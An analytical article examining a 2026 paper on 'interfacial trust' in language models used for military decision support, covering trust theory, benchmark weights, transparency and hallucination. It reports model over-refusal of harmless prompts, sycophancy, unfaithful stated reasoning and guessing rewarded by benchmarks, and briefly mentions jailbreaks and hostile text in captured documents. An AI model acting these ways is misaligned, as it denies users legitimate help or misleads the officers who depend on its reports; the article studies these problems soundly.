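# Interfacial trust between commanders and language models in decision support

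## What interfacial trust means

Interfacial trust is the confidence a person places in a language model at the point of use. Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and write in ordinary language. Perry (2026) coined the term in *Trust but Verify* while working out how American commanders should judge these models as decision-support systems. A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends but leaves the decision to a person.

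Suppose a commander asks a language model where an enemy brigade will move overnight. Within a minute, the model returns a four-page assessment that draws on several hundred reports. The staff has an hour, enough time to check perhaps a dozen claims against their sources, and the commander must either act on the unchecked claims or do without them. Perry treats this situation as normal. He argues that nobody can trace how a language model arrived at a judgment, so anyone who uses the judgment has to extend some trust, and that stopping mid-fight to question the model about its reasoning could be fatal. He wants the vetting done earlier, in testing and training.

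### Perry's two definitions

In a paper published by Air University Press in March 2026, US Air Force officer Michael Perry defines interfacial trust as a person's confidence in a language model "to act as a reliable, ethical, and mission-aligned partner". In the glossary, he instead defines it as the trust that a person forms in any AI model "at the point of interaction", and distinguishes it from the trust people have in one another.

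These definitions differ in scope. Under the glossary's wording, interfacial trust could include trust in a program that picks out tanks in drone footage, and the user's confidence need have nothing to do with ethics. The wording in the body is narrower and more useful, because it implies that trust is misplaced when the model gets facts wrong, recommends something unlawful, or gives advice that serves some aim other than the mission. Its weakness is the word "partner", because Perry ends his paper by warning officers that language models are "powerful tools—not teammates".

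"Interfacial" comes from "interface", which here means the point where two distinct systems meet, not a screen. Perry chose the word to stress that the two parties are not peers. *Transparency and Trust in Human-AI-Interaction* (2020) had already described trust in an interface, but it meant a literal one, a display that explains the output of an image-recognition system. In its framework, the user could trust the display itself, or the display could affect the user's trust in the system behind it.

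Perry describes how a model could assist with the Joint Planning Process, the steps American staffs follow to plan an operation. During mission analysis, the model would summarise strategic guidance, orders and intelligence documents and identify the essential tasks and constraints. It would then propose several courses of action, each setting out who does what, where, when and with which forces. It would simulate how the enemy might respond to each and help build the matrix the staff uses to compare them. Later it would draft annexes and parts of the operations order, write situation reports and flag departures from the timeline. Some of these outputs are much easier to check than others. An officer can compare a summary with the original order but has no equivalent source for checking a simulated enemy response.

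Perry seems to be the only person who has used the term in this sense. Searches of the web and of research archives found no other user, although they could have missed an isolated one. The paper has been out for only seven months, so the term has had little time to spread. Perry leaves the term out of his abstract and lists the role of interfacial trust among the subjects that need more research.

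### Older accounts of trust

The idea is older than the term. In *Trust in automation*, a review from the early 2000s, Lee and See defined trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and vulnerable. The agent can be a human or a machine, and it doesn't need motives or a conscience. The commander with the four-page assessment fits this definition. Lee and See argued that trust matters little in stable work that follows set procedures, but guides people when a system is too complex to understand completely and no procedure covers the situation. This fairly describes campaign planning with a language model.

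In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust between people at work as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something important to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control them. Lee and See called this the most widely used definition, though they preferred to treat trust as an attitude that precedes any willingness to act. Mayer and colleagues also named three qualities that make someone trustworthy. Ability is competence in a particular domain, benevolence is the trustee's perceived wish to do the trustor good, and integrity is adherence to principles the trustor finds acceptable.

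Ability applies easily to a language model, since an officer can count how often the model summarises an order correctly. Integrity applies if it means a pattern in the output, such as whether the recommendations stay within the law of armed conflict. Benevolence is harder to apply because it concerns what the trustee wants. Perry concedes that it is wrong to think of a language model as having character in the traditional sense, but he borrows from the human frameworks because officers already know how to use them. His grounds for trust, the "Trust Triad" of character, competence and control, come from this literature. Control fits oddly with it, because Mayer and colleagues defined trust as something a person extends regardless of control.

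McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, distinguished two kinds of trust by their source and tested the distinction on 194 managers and professionals. Cognition-based trust rests on a colleague's reliability, competence and track record, while affect-based trust rests on emotional bonds and concern for each other's welfare. Perry models interfacial trust on cognition-based trust. He regards affect-based trust in a machine as a mistake that users make when they attribute human qualities to it.

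Commanders can easily make the mistake of basing their trust in a language model on affect. The model writes fluent, courteous prose, so some trust of this kind will probably develop whatever doctrine prescribes. Lee and See described research in which people responded to computers socially. Dominant users tended to like software that told them they should definitely do something, while submissive users preferred a "perhaps". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also concluded that more autonomous and human-like systems tend to inspire trust, but cautioned that most of the studies took place in controlled settings.

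In 2023 Legood and colleagues concluded from a critical review and meta-analysis that researchers should stop using McAllister's definitions and scales for affect-based trust, because these do not adequately separate the emotional basis of trust from the cognitive one. If Legood and colleagues are right, researchers could not use those scales to distinguish an officer who trusts a model because of its record from one who trusts it because he or she has grown fond of it.

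### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is the commander's attitude to the model. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make the model deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. These include a low rate of hallucination (plausible statements that are false or baseless) and a match between its stated confidence and its accuracy. Reliance is the commander's behavior, such as signing an order that the model drafted.

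Lee and See described a causal chain in which beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Often they do not. An operator may trust an automated system but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether an operator relies on the system. A commander might also rely on a model they distrust because half the staff is asleep. Usage logs are therefore poor evidence of trust, and a survey that finds high trust does not establish that anyone acts on the advice.

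Perry does not always distinguish trust from trustworthiness. At one point he writes that his metrics quantify "a model's interfacial trust", although he defines interfacial trust as the person's. The metrics come from benchmark tests of models, so they measure trustworthiness, or part of it, and he did not measure any officer's trust.

When trust does not match trustworthiness, people rely on a system too much or too little. Lee and See called these errors misuse and disuse, and gave examples that did not involve language models. Their cases of misuse include pilots who failed to take over while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* puts the cost of that grounding at over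 $7 million. For disuse, they cited paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

Two narrower terms are now common for such errors when the machine gives advice. Automation bias is accepting a machine's recommendation when it is wrong and the person could have caught the error. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a correct recommendation because it came from a machine. An officer who rejects a machine's sound plan after examining and misjudging it has made an error, but has not shown algorithm aversion.

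Calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is at the task in hand, avoids both. It differs from model calibration, which concerns the model's own stated confidence. Lee and See added two requirements. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in a system's performance barely changes the user's trust. Functional specificity means that trust attaches to particular functions of a system rather than to the whole. A commander with high functional specificity might accept a model's summaries of orders almost unread but check its forecasts of enemy movement line by line. Perry makes a similar point about context with his dog, which he trusts not to eat food off the table as long as he is in the room.

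### Whether the field needed another term

Research on trust in machines already had many terms when Perry added his. Lee and See had earlier tried to reconcile many definitions and apparently conflicting findings. *The concept of trust in interdisciplinary research on human-AI interaction*, from the German research institute bidt, reports that the definition still varies by discipline and proposes a working model with parts that each project can customise. *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies* (2022) separates "functionality trust", which concerns what a system does, from "human-like trust", which concerns the agent itself and is associated with perceptions of fairness and justice. Perry's "reliable" belongs with functionality trust and his "ethical" mostly with human-like trust. The 2022 paper hypothesises that the two have different causes and effects, so a term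 that combines them may hide differences between them.

Some critics would drop the word "trust" altogether. As Balis and O'Neill (2022) recount in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, these critics argue that trust presupposes goodwill or moral integrity in the trustee, and that present AI systems have no intentions, so "trust" is the wrong word for what people feel towards them. Balis and O'Neill note that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson goes further, arguing that nobody needs to trust an AI because engineers can build it for accountability and people can hold other people responsible when it fails. Balis and O'Neill keep the word but use it to mean only positive expectations of a system's performance, with no assumption about motive. Perry's "ethical" partner restores some of the moral meaning they removed. That is defensible if "ethical" describes the model's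 recommendations, which evaluators can test, but as a claim about the model's inner disposition it would contradict Perry's own warning against treating models as human.

The best case for a new term is that the older idea of reliability does not fit language models well. The US Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* observes that militaries mostly understand trust as computational reliability, meaning whether tests have shown a system to be accurate and consistent under its expected conditions of use. This works for a classifier that identifies enemy vehicles, because operators can in principle find out whether it was right, and engineers can retrain it if it was wrong. A language model's contribution to intelligence analysis or operational planning is harder to check, because a staff carries out only one course of action, the enemy and luck affect the result, and nobody learns how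 the rejected options would have gone. The term "mission-aligned" at least names a quality that an accuracy score does not measure.

A more exact term might also clarify policy language. Britain's Strategic Defence Review refers to AI reaching "the necessary levels of capability and trust", and *Bullshit & Botshit*, an essay on the British military website Wavell Room, asks what that is supposed to mean. An answer would have to specify who trusts which model, and for what, all of which Lee and See's vocabulary can already express. To be useful in research, interfacial trust would need its own scale and some evidence that the scale predicts reliance better than existing ones. Perry offers neither, and for now the term is a convenient label for a situation that older concepts describe quite well.

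### Good advice, bad advice and general suspicion

A hypothetical example shows the value of calibrated trust. A language model makes 100 recommendations, and 80 are right. The staff gets the answer right 70% of the time when it rejects a recommendation and redoes the work alone.

| What the staff does | Right among those accepted | Right among those redone | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all 100 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
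| Rejects 25 at random | 60 of 75 | 17.5 of 25 | 77.5 |
| Rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones and 10 of the 80 right ones | 70 of 75 | 17.5 of 25 | 87.5 |

The second and third staffs both accept 75% of the model's recommendations, but the third does better by ten decisions because it can tell good advice from bad. The second staff is suspicious without making that distinction, and would have done better to accept everything. Measuring only how often each staff relied on the model would miss the difference in their results.

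If the staff rejects *w* wrong recommendations and *r* right ones, the expected total of right decisions is 80 + 0.7*w* − 0.3*r*. Each wrong recommendation rejected adds 0.7 to the total, and each right one rejected subtracts 0.3. Rejection therefore raises the expected total only when more than 30% of the rejected recommendations are wrong. Random rejection lowers it, because only 20% of the model's recommendations are wrong.

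Matching the overall rate of acceptance to the model's reliability does not help either. A staff that knows the model is right 80% of the time and accepts 80 of its 100 recommendations at random ends up with 78 right decisions. Its trust is calibrated on average but has no resolution, because it is as likely to accept a wrong recommendation as a right one.

The example assumes that the staff does as well on the problems the model got wrong as on the others. That may be too optimistic, since both can fail on a hard problem. If the staff solves only 40% of the model's failures, selective rejection still yields 83 right decisions, while random rejection falls to 76.

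## Judging a model as one judges a junior officer

To reject a model's bad advice without also rejecting the good, a staff must know where the model tends to fail. Perry proposes to find out by treating language models as junior lieutenants, "flawed, capable, and in need of constant evaluation". Under his Trust Triad, the commander evaluates character, competence and control. Character is how well the model's output fits the ethics and strategic aims of the force. Competence is how accurate the model is and how well it holds up under difficult conditions. Control is whether people can understand, audit and overrule it.

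Officers judge a lieutenant by intent, integrity, capability and results, and Perry argues that the same criteria work for a complex and unpredictable machine. Most of the tests under his headings come from one benchmark, *TrustLLM*. In it, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 500 papers, named eight aspects of trustworthiness and tested 16 language models on six of them, using more than 30 datasets. Perry sorted the eight aspects into his triad and decided how much each should count in war.

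### Character

Character covers machine ethics, fairness and safety. According to *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), the benchmark divides machine ethics into implicit ethics (agreement with people's general moral standards), explicit ethics (conduct in particular ethical situations) and emotional awareness, which includes understanding human emotions. Most of the tests are simple. In the ETHICS dataset a model labels an act "wrong" or "not wrong", and in Social Chemistry 101 it chooses between "good", "neutral" and "bad".

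Perry admits that these datasets capture general moral intuitions and do not closely match the principles that govern American military conduct. He is somewhat encouraged by a study in which people rated GPT-4o's moral advice slightly above that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. However, advising newspaper readers is very different from making a judgment about civilian deaths in an air strike.

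The fairness tests check for stereotypes and for bias in how a model values people. In one, the model must predict salaries from details that include sex and race. Perry cares about fairness partly because bias produces bad analysis. A model that has learned a stereotype of an adversary may lead an intelligence officer to misread the adversary's actions.

Perry is more sceptical about safety. Developers train public chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and safety benchmarks reward refusal. He argues that much of this caution is unsuitable for a headquarters. In Do-Not-Answer, a collection of prompts that a responsible public model should decline, he finds whole categories that a military model may need to answer. Cyber defence teams have to understand malware, bomb disposal officers have to understand explosives, and psychological operations can lawfully use deception. Models also refuse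 by mistake. Sun and colleagues found that the smallest of Meta's Llama 2 models they tested declined 57% of a set of harmless prompts.

This is a good argument against the tests, but Perry doesn't apply it to his own weights. TrustLLM's website, *A Comprehensive Study of Trustworthiness in Large Language Models*, lists Do-Not-Answer among the datasets behind its misuse score, which rises the more a model refuses. If a military model ought to answer many of those prompts, refusing them shouldn't raise its score, and the score should have a weight near zero until someone rewrites the test. Perry gives it 1.1, so his framework rewards some of the refusals he objects to.

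He also plays down the importance of resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's restrictions, because the users will be trained people on secure networks. That reasoning addresses hostile users, but staff might still feed the model hostile text in captured documents or foreign broadcasts.

### Competence

Perry divides competence into truthfulness, robustness and privacy. Truthfulness covers the knowledge a model gained from training (internal knowledge), how well it judges a claim against supplied evidence (external knowledge), and how often it hallucinates. It also covers sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and adversarial factuality, the ability to detect and correct a false statement in the user's question.

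Robustness concerns bad and unfamiliar inputs. Military text is full of typing errors, poor scans and garbled transcriptions, which the benchmark imitates by corrupting its prompts. When Sun and colleagues compared the models' answers to open-ended prompts before and after the corruption, the average similarity in meaning ranged from 88% for the worst model to almost 98% for the best. The models differed far more on inputs unlike those in their training. GPT-4 declined more than 80% of the requests that lay outside what a model could handle, while the weakest model declined 0.4%. Perry thinks this matters because wars keep producing situations that are not in the training data.

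He first calls privacy paramount, since military models will handle classified information and a leak could do severe damage. He then gives three reasons to discount it: strict privacy rules may make it harder to process large and varied data quickly, the Pentagon does not include privacy among its five core principles for responsible AI, and secure networks and classification rules already reduce the risk.

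The last reason is only partly convincing. A secure network keeps outsiders away from the model, but it may not stop the model from passing a secret to someone on the network who isn't cleared to see it. The benchmark provides little evidence about that danger, because its leakage test checks whether a model will reveal private details from the e-mails of Enron, the collapsed energy company. Perry therefore has good grounds for giving this test a low weight, but weaker grounds for giving a low weight to secrecy itself.

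### Control, and whether a machine must explain itself

Control consists of transparency and accountability. A model is transparent to the extent that the people concerned can understand how it works and why it made a given recommendation. Accountability requires a human final decision, a log of the model's inputs and outputs, and a clear rule about who tasks the model and who acts on its output. Having a human in the loop is too low a standard, since an officer who signs a draft order without reading it is also in the loop. Perry sets this standard by writing that a chatbot keeps a human in the loop by its nature, because a person writes the prompt and interprets the answer.

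Perry begins his case against real-time transparency by observing that people are opaque too. A company commander may swear that terrain and doctrine determined his manoeuvre when fatigue and fear shaped it. Perry cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who described the mind as "a politician, not a scientist", better at justifying conclusions than at discovering them. Nobody asks an officer which neurons fired before he ordered a flanking attack, so Perry sees no reason to demand the equivalent from a machine. He would judge a model by whether it behaves consistently, ethically and within acceptable margins of error.

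Perry does want explanations after the fighting. His example is Operation Eagle Claw, the failed American attempt in 1980 to rescue hostages from Iran. The review afterwards found breakdowns in planning, coordination and risk assessment by following the trail of decisions, without access to anyone's inner workings. He wants language models to record a similar trail, as a fighter jet's flight recorder does.

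Models sometimes give reasons that do not reflect how they reached their answer, so an explanation a commander demands during a battle might be false as well as slow.

But models differ from people in ways this comparison leaves out. A commander has been a junior officer, knows roughly what mistakes tired or frightened people make, and can relieve a subordinate who keeps making mistakes. A model's mistakes may follow no pattern a commander would recognise, and a model has no career to lose. Perry himself says that his trust in his dog fades once accountability is gone. He also writes that military leaders "do not—and should not—trust things they cannot understand", which is hard to reconcile with telling them to rely on vetting alone.

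The neuron argument is also directed against a demand that few commanders would make. A commander who reads that an enemy brigade will move tonight wants to know which reports support the claim, as he would if a human analyst had made it. Perry describes a system that highlights the phrases in a mission report that a threat assessment is based on. An officer could check a highlighted phrase in seconds, and would usually have time to, because most of the work Perry has in mind is planning. His argument is strongest for decisions made in seconds, such as intercepting a missile, but a staff is unlikely to consult a chatbot for those.

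The unreliability of stated reasons is also a problem for his own remedy. A log of inputs and outputs is sound evidence after a failure, but a log of the model's stated reasoning may be no more reliable than the reasons the company commander gives.

Perry had no data for comparing models on control, because Sun and colleagues had found transparency and accountability too difficult to benchmark. He proposes two new measures. The Transparency Evaluation Score would measure how well a model can explain itself, both to lay users and through technical audits. It might combine how satisfied users are with the explanations, how clearly the system identifies the inputs that mattered, and how often it hallucinates. The Attribution Traceability Score would measure whether someone can trace a recommendation to specific inputs, decisions or human interactions.

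Perry gives no formula for the transparency or traceability score. The transparency score would count hallucination twice, since truthfulness already covers it, and a measure of satisfaction could reward explanations that please the user. The traceability score is more promising because evaluators could test it by planting a known report and checking whether they can trace its effect. Even a perfect trace would only show what happened, and investigators would still need a rule about who answers for it. Until the scores exist, Perry wants evaluators to use simulations, interviews and teams that try to make the model fail. The commander should ask whether he can understand why the model recommended a course of action, and whether he could establish responsibility if the recommendation were wrong.

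### The weights

Perry assigns a weight to each of 22 measures according to how much damage he thinks a failure would do in war.

| Weight | Measures |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | Internal knowledge; adversarial factuality |
| 1.4 | External knowledge; hallucination; unfamiliar inputs; explicit ethics (ETHICS dataset) |
| 1.3 | Noisy inputs; ethics in clear-cut cases; transparency; accountability |
| 1.2 | Social norms; stereotypes; disparagement; jailbreaks |
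| 1.1 | Ethics in ambiguous cases; preference bias; misuse; exaggerated refusal; sycophancy |
| 1.0 | Toxic language; emotional awareness |
| 0.8 | Privacy |

He ranks internal knowledge and adversarial factuality highest because of the Iraq war, in which poor intelligence about weapons of mass destruction shaped American policy. He fears that a model that generates false confidence could repeat the error faster and on a larger scale. He ranks hallucination just below them because an invented supply shortage could misdirect materiel, and an invented enemy movement could send surveillance aircraft to the wrong place. His example for noisy inputs is the American codebreakers who worked out Japanese plans for Midway from incomplete intercepts in 1942.

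Explicit ethics gets a weight of 1.4 because a model that advises on a drone strike must understand proportionality and necessity. The score comes from the ETHICS dataset, which labels general moral scenarios "wrong" or "not wrong" and does not test the law of armed conflict. The benchmark's ranking card and Perry's weighting table classify the dataset as explicit ethics, but the website and Perry's text classify it as implicit.

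The low weight for sycophancy is the hardest to defend. Perry reasons that a model that mirrors its user's biases seldom causes a catastrophe by itself, although he mentions the strategic optimism of the Vietnam War as a warning about tools that echo flawed assumptions. Yet he gives a weight of 1.5 to correcting a user's false statement, and Sun and colleagues found that the less sycophantic models were also better at this. The two measures still differ, because a commander may favour a bad plan without stating anything false, and then only resistance to sycophancy would help.

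### How Perry compared the models

Sun and colleagues published a card that ranks the 16 models on 31 tests and shows only the top eight places in each. Perry took the ranks for 13 of the models, set his weights beside them, and put the most heavily weighted tests first. He then looked at which models did best on those tests rather than calculating weighted scores, because the raw results came in units too different to add together. He concluded that the models from OpenAI and Meta were the strongest candidates for military decision support. To show the danger of relying on one strength, he used a small model from the French company Mistral that came second on internal knowledge but did poorly on almost everything else.

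Some of Perry's verdicts do not match the source. He calls GPT-4 comparatively weak in explicit ethics and external knowledge, but Sun and colleagues ranked it first on both, as does another version of *TrustLLM*. Neither row of Perry's table contains a first place, so GPT-4's results were probably left out when the table was copied, and he read the gaps as poor performance. The same may have happened to ChatGPT, which he faults on implicit ethics. It ranked first in cases with a clear right answer, although it fell outside the top eight in ambiguous ones.

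A model's rank is also a poor guide to whether it is fit for a commander to use, because even the best model may perform badly. GPT-4 was the most accurate at recognising stereotypes, but it was right only 65% of the time. Most of the models scored below 70% on moral questions with clear answers.

Perry found that models that did well on his most heavily weighted tests also tended to do well on the rest, and he regards this as support for the weighting. Sun and colleagues had found a similar pattern without his weights. In their results, trustworthiness rose with general ability, and the rankings often resembled ordinary capability leaderboards. The pattern probably arose because some models were better overall than others.

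The rankings are now out of date. The benchmark paper appeared in January 2024, more than two years before Perry's. OpenAI's flagship is now GPT-6 Astra, which the company began releasing in September 2026, according to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Meta has moved from the Llama series to Muse Spark, as Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (April 2026). The benchmark's successor, *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), covers the same six aspects and changes its test items over time, since a model can memorise a fixed test. Perry's method could still be useful, but only if someone repeats the comparison with current models.

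### What the weights would do

If an evaluator multiplied the scores by the weights, little would change. Two invented models, each scored from 0 to 1 on internal knowledge and on resisting sycophancy, illustrate this.

| | Knowledge | Resisting sycophancy | Unweighted total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.40 | 1.90 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.50 | 1.93 |

With Perry's weights, model A scores 1.5 × 0.9 + 1.1 × 0.5 = 1.90 and model B scores 1.5 × 0.7 + 1.1 × 0.8 = 1.93. B scores higher with or without the weights, although Perry calls factual accuracy nonnegotiable and B is clearly less knowledgeable. A is ahead by 0.2 on knowledge and behind by 0.3 on sycophancy, so it would score higher than B only if knowledge counted more than 1.5 times as much as sycophancy. Perry's weights make it count about 1.36 times as much.

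The same holds across the whole framework. Five of the 22 measures, or about 23%, are measures of truthfulness, and Perry's weights raise their share of the total to about 26%. Character still outweighs competence, by 13.9 to 10.4, because it has twelve measures and competence has eight.

The number of tests can reverse his priorities. His framework lists privacy once, at 0.8, but his comparison table splits it into six tests and gives each 0.8. If an evaluator added these up, privacy would count for 4.8, while internal knowledge and adversarial factuality together would count for 3.0. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to average the privacy tests first.

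A minimum score expresses "nonnegotiable" better than a weighted sum, in which a high score elsewhere can always make up for a low one. If the force required at least 0.8 on knowledge, model B would fail however well it resisted flattery. If it also required 0.6 on sycophancy, model A would fail too, and the staff would have to wait for a better model. Perry comes close to this when he says that a model unable to maintain factual accuracy "should be grounded".

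### Context and responsibility

Perry argues that trust depends on context, and warns that a model that scores well in research and development may not do so in combat. He criticises existing benchmarks for neglecting the stakes of military work, but then uses one of them, TrustLLM. Its datasets for testing knowledge include general questions based on Wikipedia and claims about climate change and COVID-19. For unfamiliar inputs, it lists product reviews from an online shop and synthetic medical cases. Giving these tests a weight of 1.4 or 1.5 makes them count for more, but does not add any questions about enemy forces.

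In his defence, he was writing about what officers could use at the time. He presents the comparison as a guide to further experiments and informed purchasing, not a final verdict, and reasonably calls for battlefield-specific hallucination tests and trials across the whole planning process. Still, the comparison applies weights that reflect his view of war to scores from civilian tasks.

A more serious problem is that his account of responsibility is inconsistent. He opens the discussion of control with Admiral Rickover's remark that a person who delegates responsibility still has it, and he repeatedly says that a model cannot absolve a commander. Yet he also says that when a model gives unexpected advice, responsibility should rest with "those who understand the systems best: their creators" until policy settles the matter.

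A lawyer could reconcile the two positions by holding the developer responsible for defects in the model and the commander responsible for the decision to act, but Perry does not make that distinction. One reason to involve developers is that, of the 20 strategies for making models more trustworthy identified in *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues, 2025), 16 were the developers' responsibility. But a developer does not know which brigade the commander is asking about or how much time the staff has to check the answer. And if officers believe the company will be held responsible for a bad recommendation, they have less reason to look for one.

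### Whether to give models human traits

Perry closes by warning against treating language models as human. They write fluently and with apparent empathy, but he argues that their output comes from statistical patterns and that a confident answer may well be wrong. He calls the habit of seeing human instincts in them "an operational hazard".

Perry's own framework encourages the habit, both by using the word "partner" and by asking officers to think of a model as a lieutenant with character. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues collected 18 definitions of trust and trustworthiness, and the source of one warns that applying ideas such as benevolence to information technology risks making it seem human. Perry answers that people apply such ideas to automated systems anyway, and he may be right. An instructor could still drop the language of character and keep the useful practice of checking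 a newcomer's work closely before relying on it.

Dreslin and Baweja, of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, recommend the opposite. In *Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda*, they advise designers to build trust by "anthropomorphizing algorithms", which means giving them human traits. They worry about people who trust a machine too little. They cite experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which more than 2,000 participants forecast student performance and airline passenger numbers with advice from a person or an algorithm that was not a language model. Participants preferred the human adviser even after seeing the algorithm do better. The human's error was larger than the algorithm's by roughly 15% to 29% in the student forecasts and 90% to 97% in the airline forecasts.

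Dreslin and Baweja offer three explanations for people's distrust of machines. Trust between people draws on benevolence, integrity, ability and predictability, and a machine can offer only the last two. People also blame machines readily, perhaps because they expect computers to always be right or because blaming a machine relieves their guilt, but they forgive a colleague who seems to want to improve. Finally, people have long practice at quickly trusting strangers but little at trusting machines. If people distrust machines because machines lack human qualities, imitating those qualities might remove the distrust.

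The evidence for that remedy is thin, and none of it compares a machine that has human traits with the same machine without them. Only three experimental studies met the review's criteria, and the other two found that people trusted machines too much. In one, 175 participants who compared images accepted wrong advice when it looked convincing. In the other, 30 participants playing quality inspectors at a glass factory relied too much on a monitoring system. Dreslin and Baweja also analysed 46 comments from eight laboratory employees who had rated a language model's answers. The employees complained about errors, irrelevant material and facts they could not check, and one called the model too "chatty".

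Both papers accept that machines have no feelings or goodwill. They differ over which mistake to worry about, and the answer depends on how well users can judge the advice. A warmer manner would presumably make people accept more recommendations, both sound and unsound. In the earlier example of 100 recommendations, a push towards accepting everything would help the staff that rejected advice at random, but the staff that could tell good advice from bad would make 7.5 fewer right decisions.

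## Whether a model knows what to say

Perry writes that interfacial trust is about whether a model "knows what to say". Evaluators can't test this directly, but they can test at least seven abilities that it covers. Suppose a commander asks a language model where an enemy brigade is.

| Ability | How to test it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Stating what is true | Ask when the answer is on record | The model names the wrong town |
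| Knowing how sure to be | Compare stated confidence with results over many answers | Answers marked "90% certain" are right 60% of the time |
| Abstaining | Ask when no report gives the location | The model names a town anyway |
| Correcting a false premise | Ask when the brigade crossed the river, though it never did | The model supplies a date |
| Resisting the user's preferred answer | Add that the commander thinks the brigade went south | The answer moves south |
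| Giving consistent advice | Reword the question or ask it again | The location changes |
| Answering legitimate questions | Ask about the range of the brigade's air defences | The model refuses |

The systems in this section are all language models, and some also accept images. None of the tests had officers as participants, and most used civilian questions.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

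Their explanation begins with pretraining, in which a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. They prove that this stage would produce errors even if every sentence in the text were true. The proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Half the statements to be sorted come from the training text and half are random errors, and the model's own probabilities do the sorting: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The result is a lower limit on how often the model writes something false:

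error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid responses and E the number of plausible wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration and is usually small after pretraining. For a birthday, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364, so V/E is tiny. A model rarely misspells because correct spelling follows patterns it can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can sort the right date from the wrong ones little better than by chance. Most of the dates it writes will therefore be wrong.

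Kalai and colleagues also estimate how common such gaps are. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect a model that has only been pretrained to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The estimate uses Alan Turing's method for gauging how much remains unseen from the share of things seen only once in a sample. The position of an enemy brigade last night is an extreme case, because the developer collected the training text before then.

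Hallucination is still not inevitable in a finished product. A system that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be of little use to a planning staff. Developers also adjust models after pretraining, partly to stop them stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing survives this stage because developers want high scores on tests that reward it. If a test scores a wrong answer the same as a blank, guessing can only raise the score. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could score it below a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

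Their remedy is to state in each test question how confident the model must be before it answers. Call that threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right that the brigade is in a certain town, and the staff wants at least 75%. The penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, although the paper prints it as 2, apparently by mistake. Naming the town has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Under ordinary right-or-wrong marking, the same guess has an expected score of +0.6.

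The penalty represents how bad a mistake is compared with how good a right answer is. If the commander only wants to know where to send a drone, a mistake wastes a flight, and a threshold of 50% might be enough. The penalty is then 1, and the guess is worth +0.2. If the commander intends to shell the town, a threshold of 90% raises the penalty to 9, and the same guess is worth −3. A model that has learned one fixed level of caution will therefore be too cautious or not cautious enough for some of the staff's questions, which is a good reason to state the threshold each time.

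Kalai and colleagues prove their claim about pretraining, but their claim about marking rests on an argument about incentives, which they did not test by training the same model under both marking schemes. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, provides some support. It tested successive versions of Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of adjustment. The adjustments improved abstention overall, though not on questions that lacked essential context. However, the final stage, which rewards answers that can be verified as correct, made abstention worse, as one would expect if rewarding only right answers teaches a model to guess.

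### Hallucination in current models

The company Artificial Analysis (2025) runs a test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, that does penalise wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0, which is the rule above with a threshold of 50%. The final score ranges from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right gets 0.

Scores have risen quickly. In the first results, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led a later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis with 33. On the company's current leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra leads with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. The company may have changed the test between editions, so the exact gains are uncertain, but an improvement this large is probably real.

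The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. A model can therefore score higher by answering more questions correctly or by declining to answer ones it would get wrong. Anyone who also has the model's accuracy can work out how often it answered wrongly and how often it declined to answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
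|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

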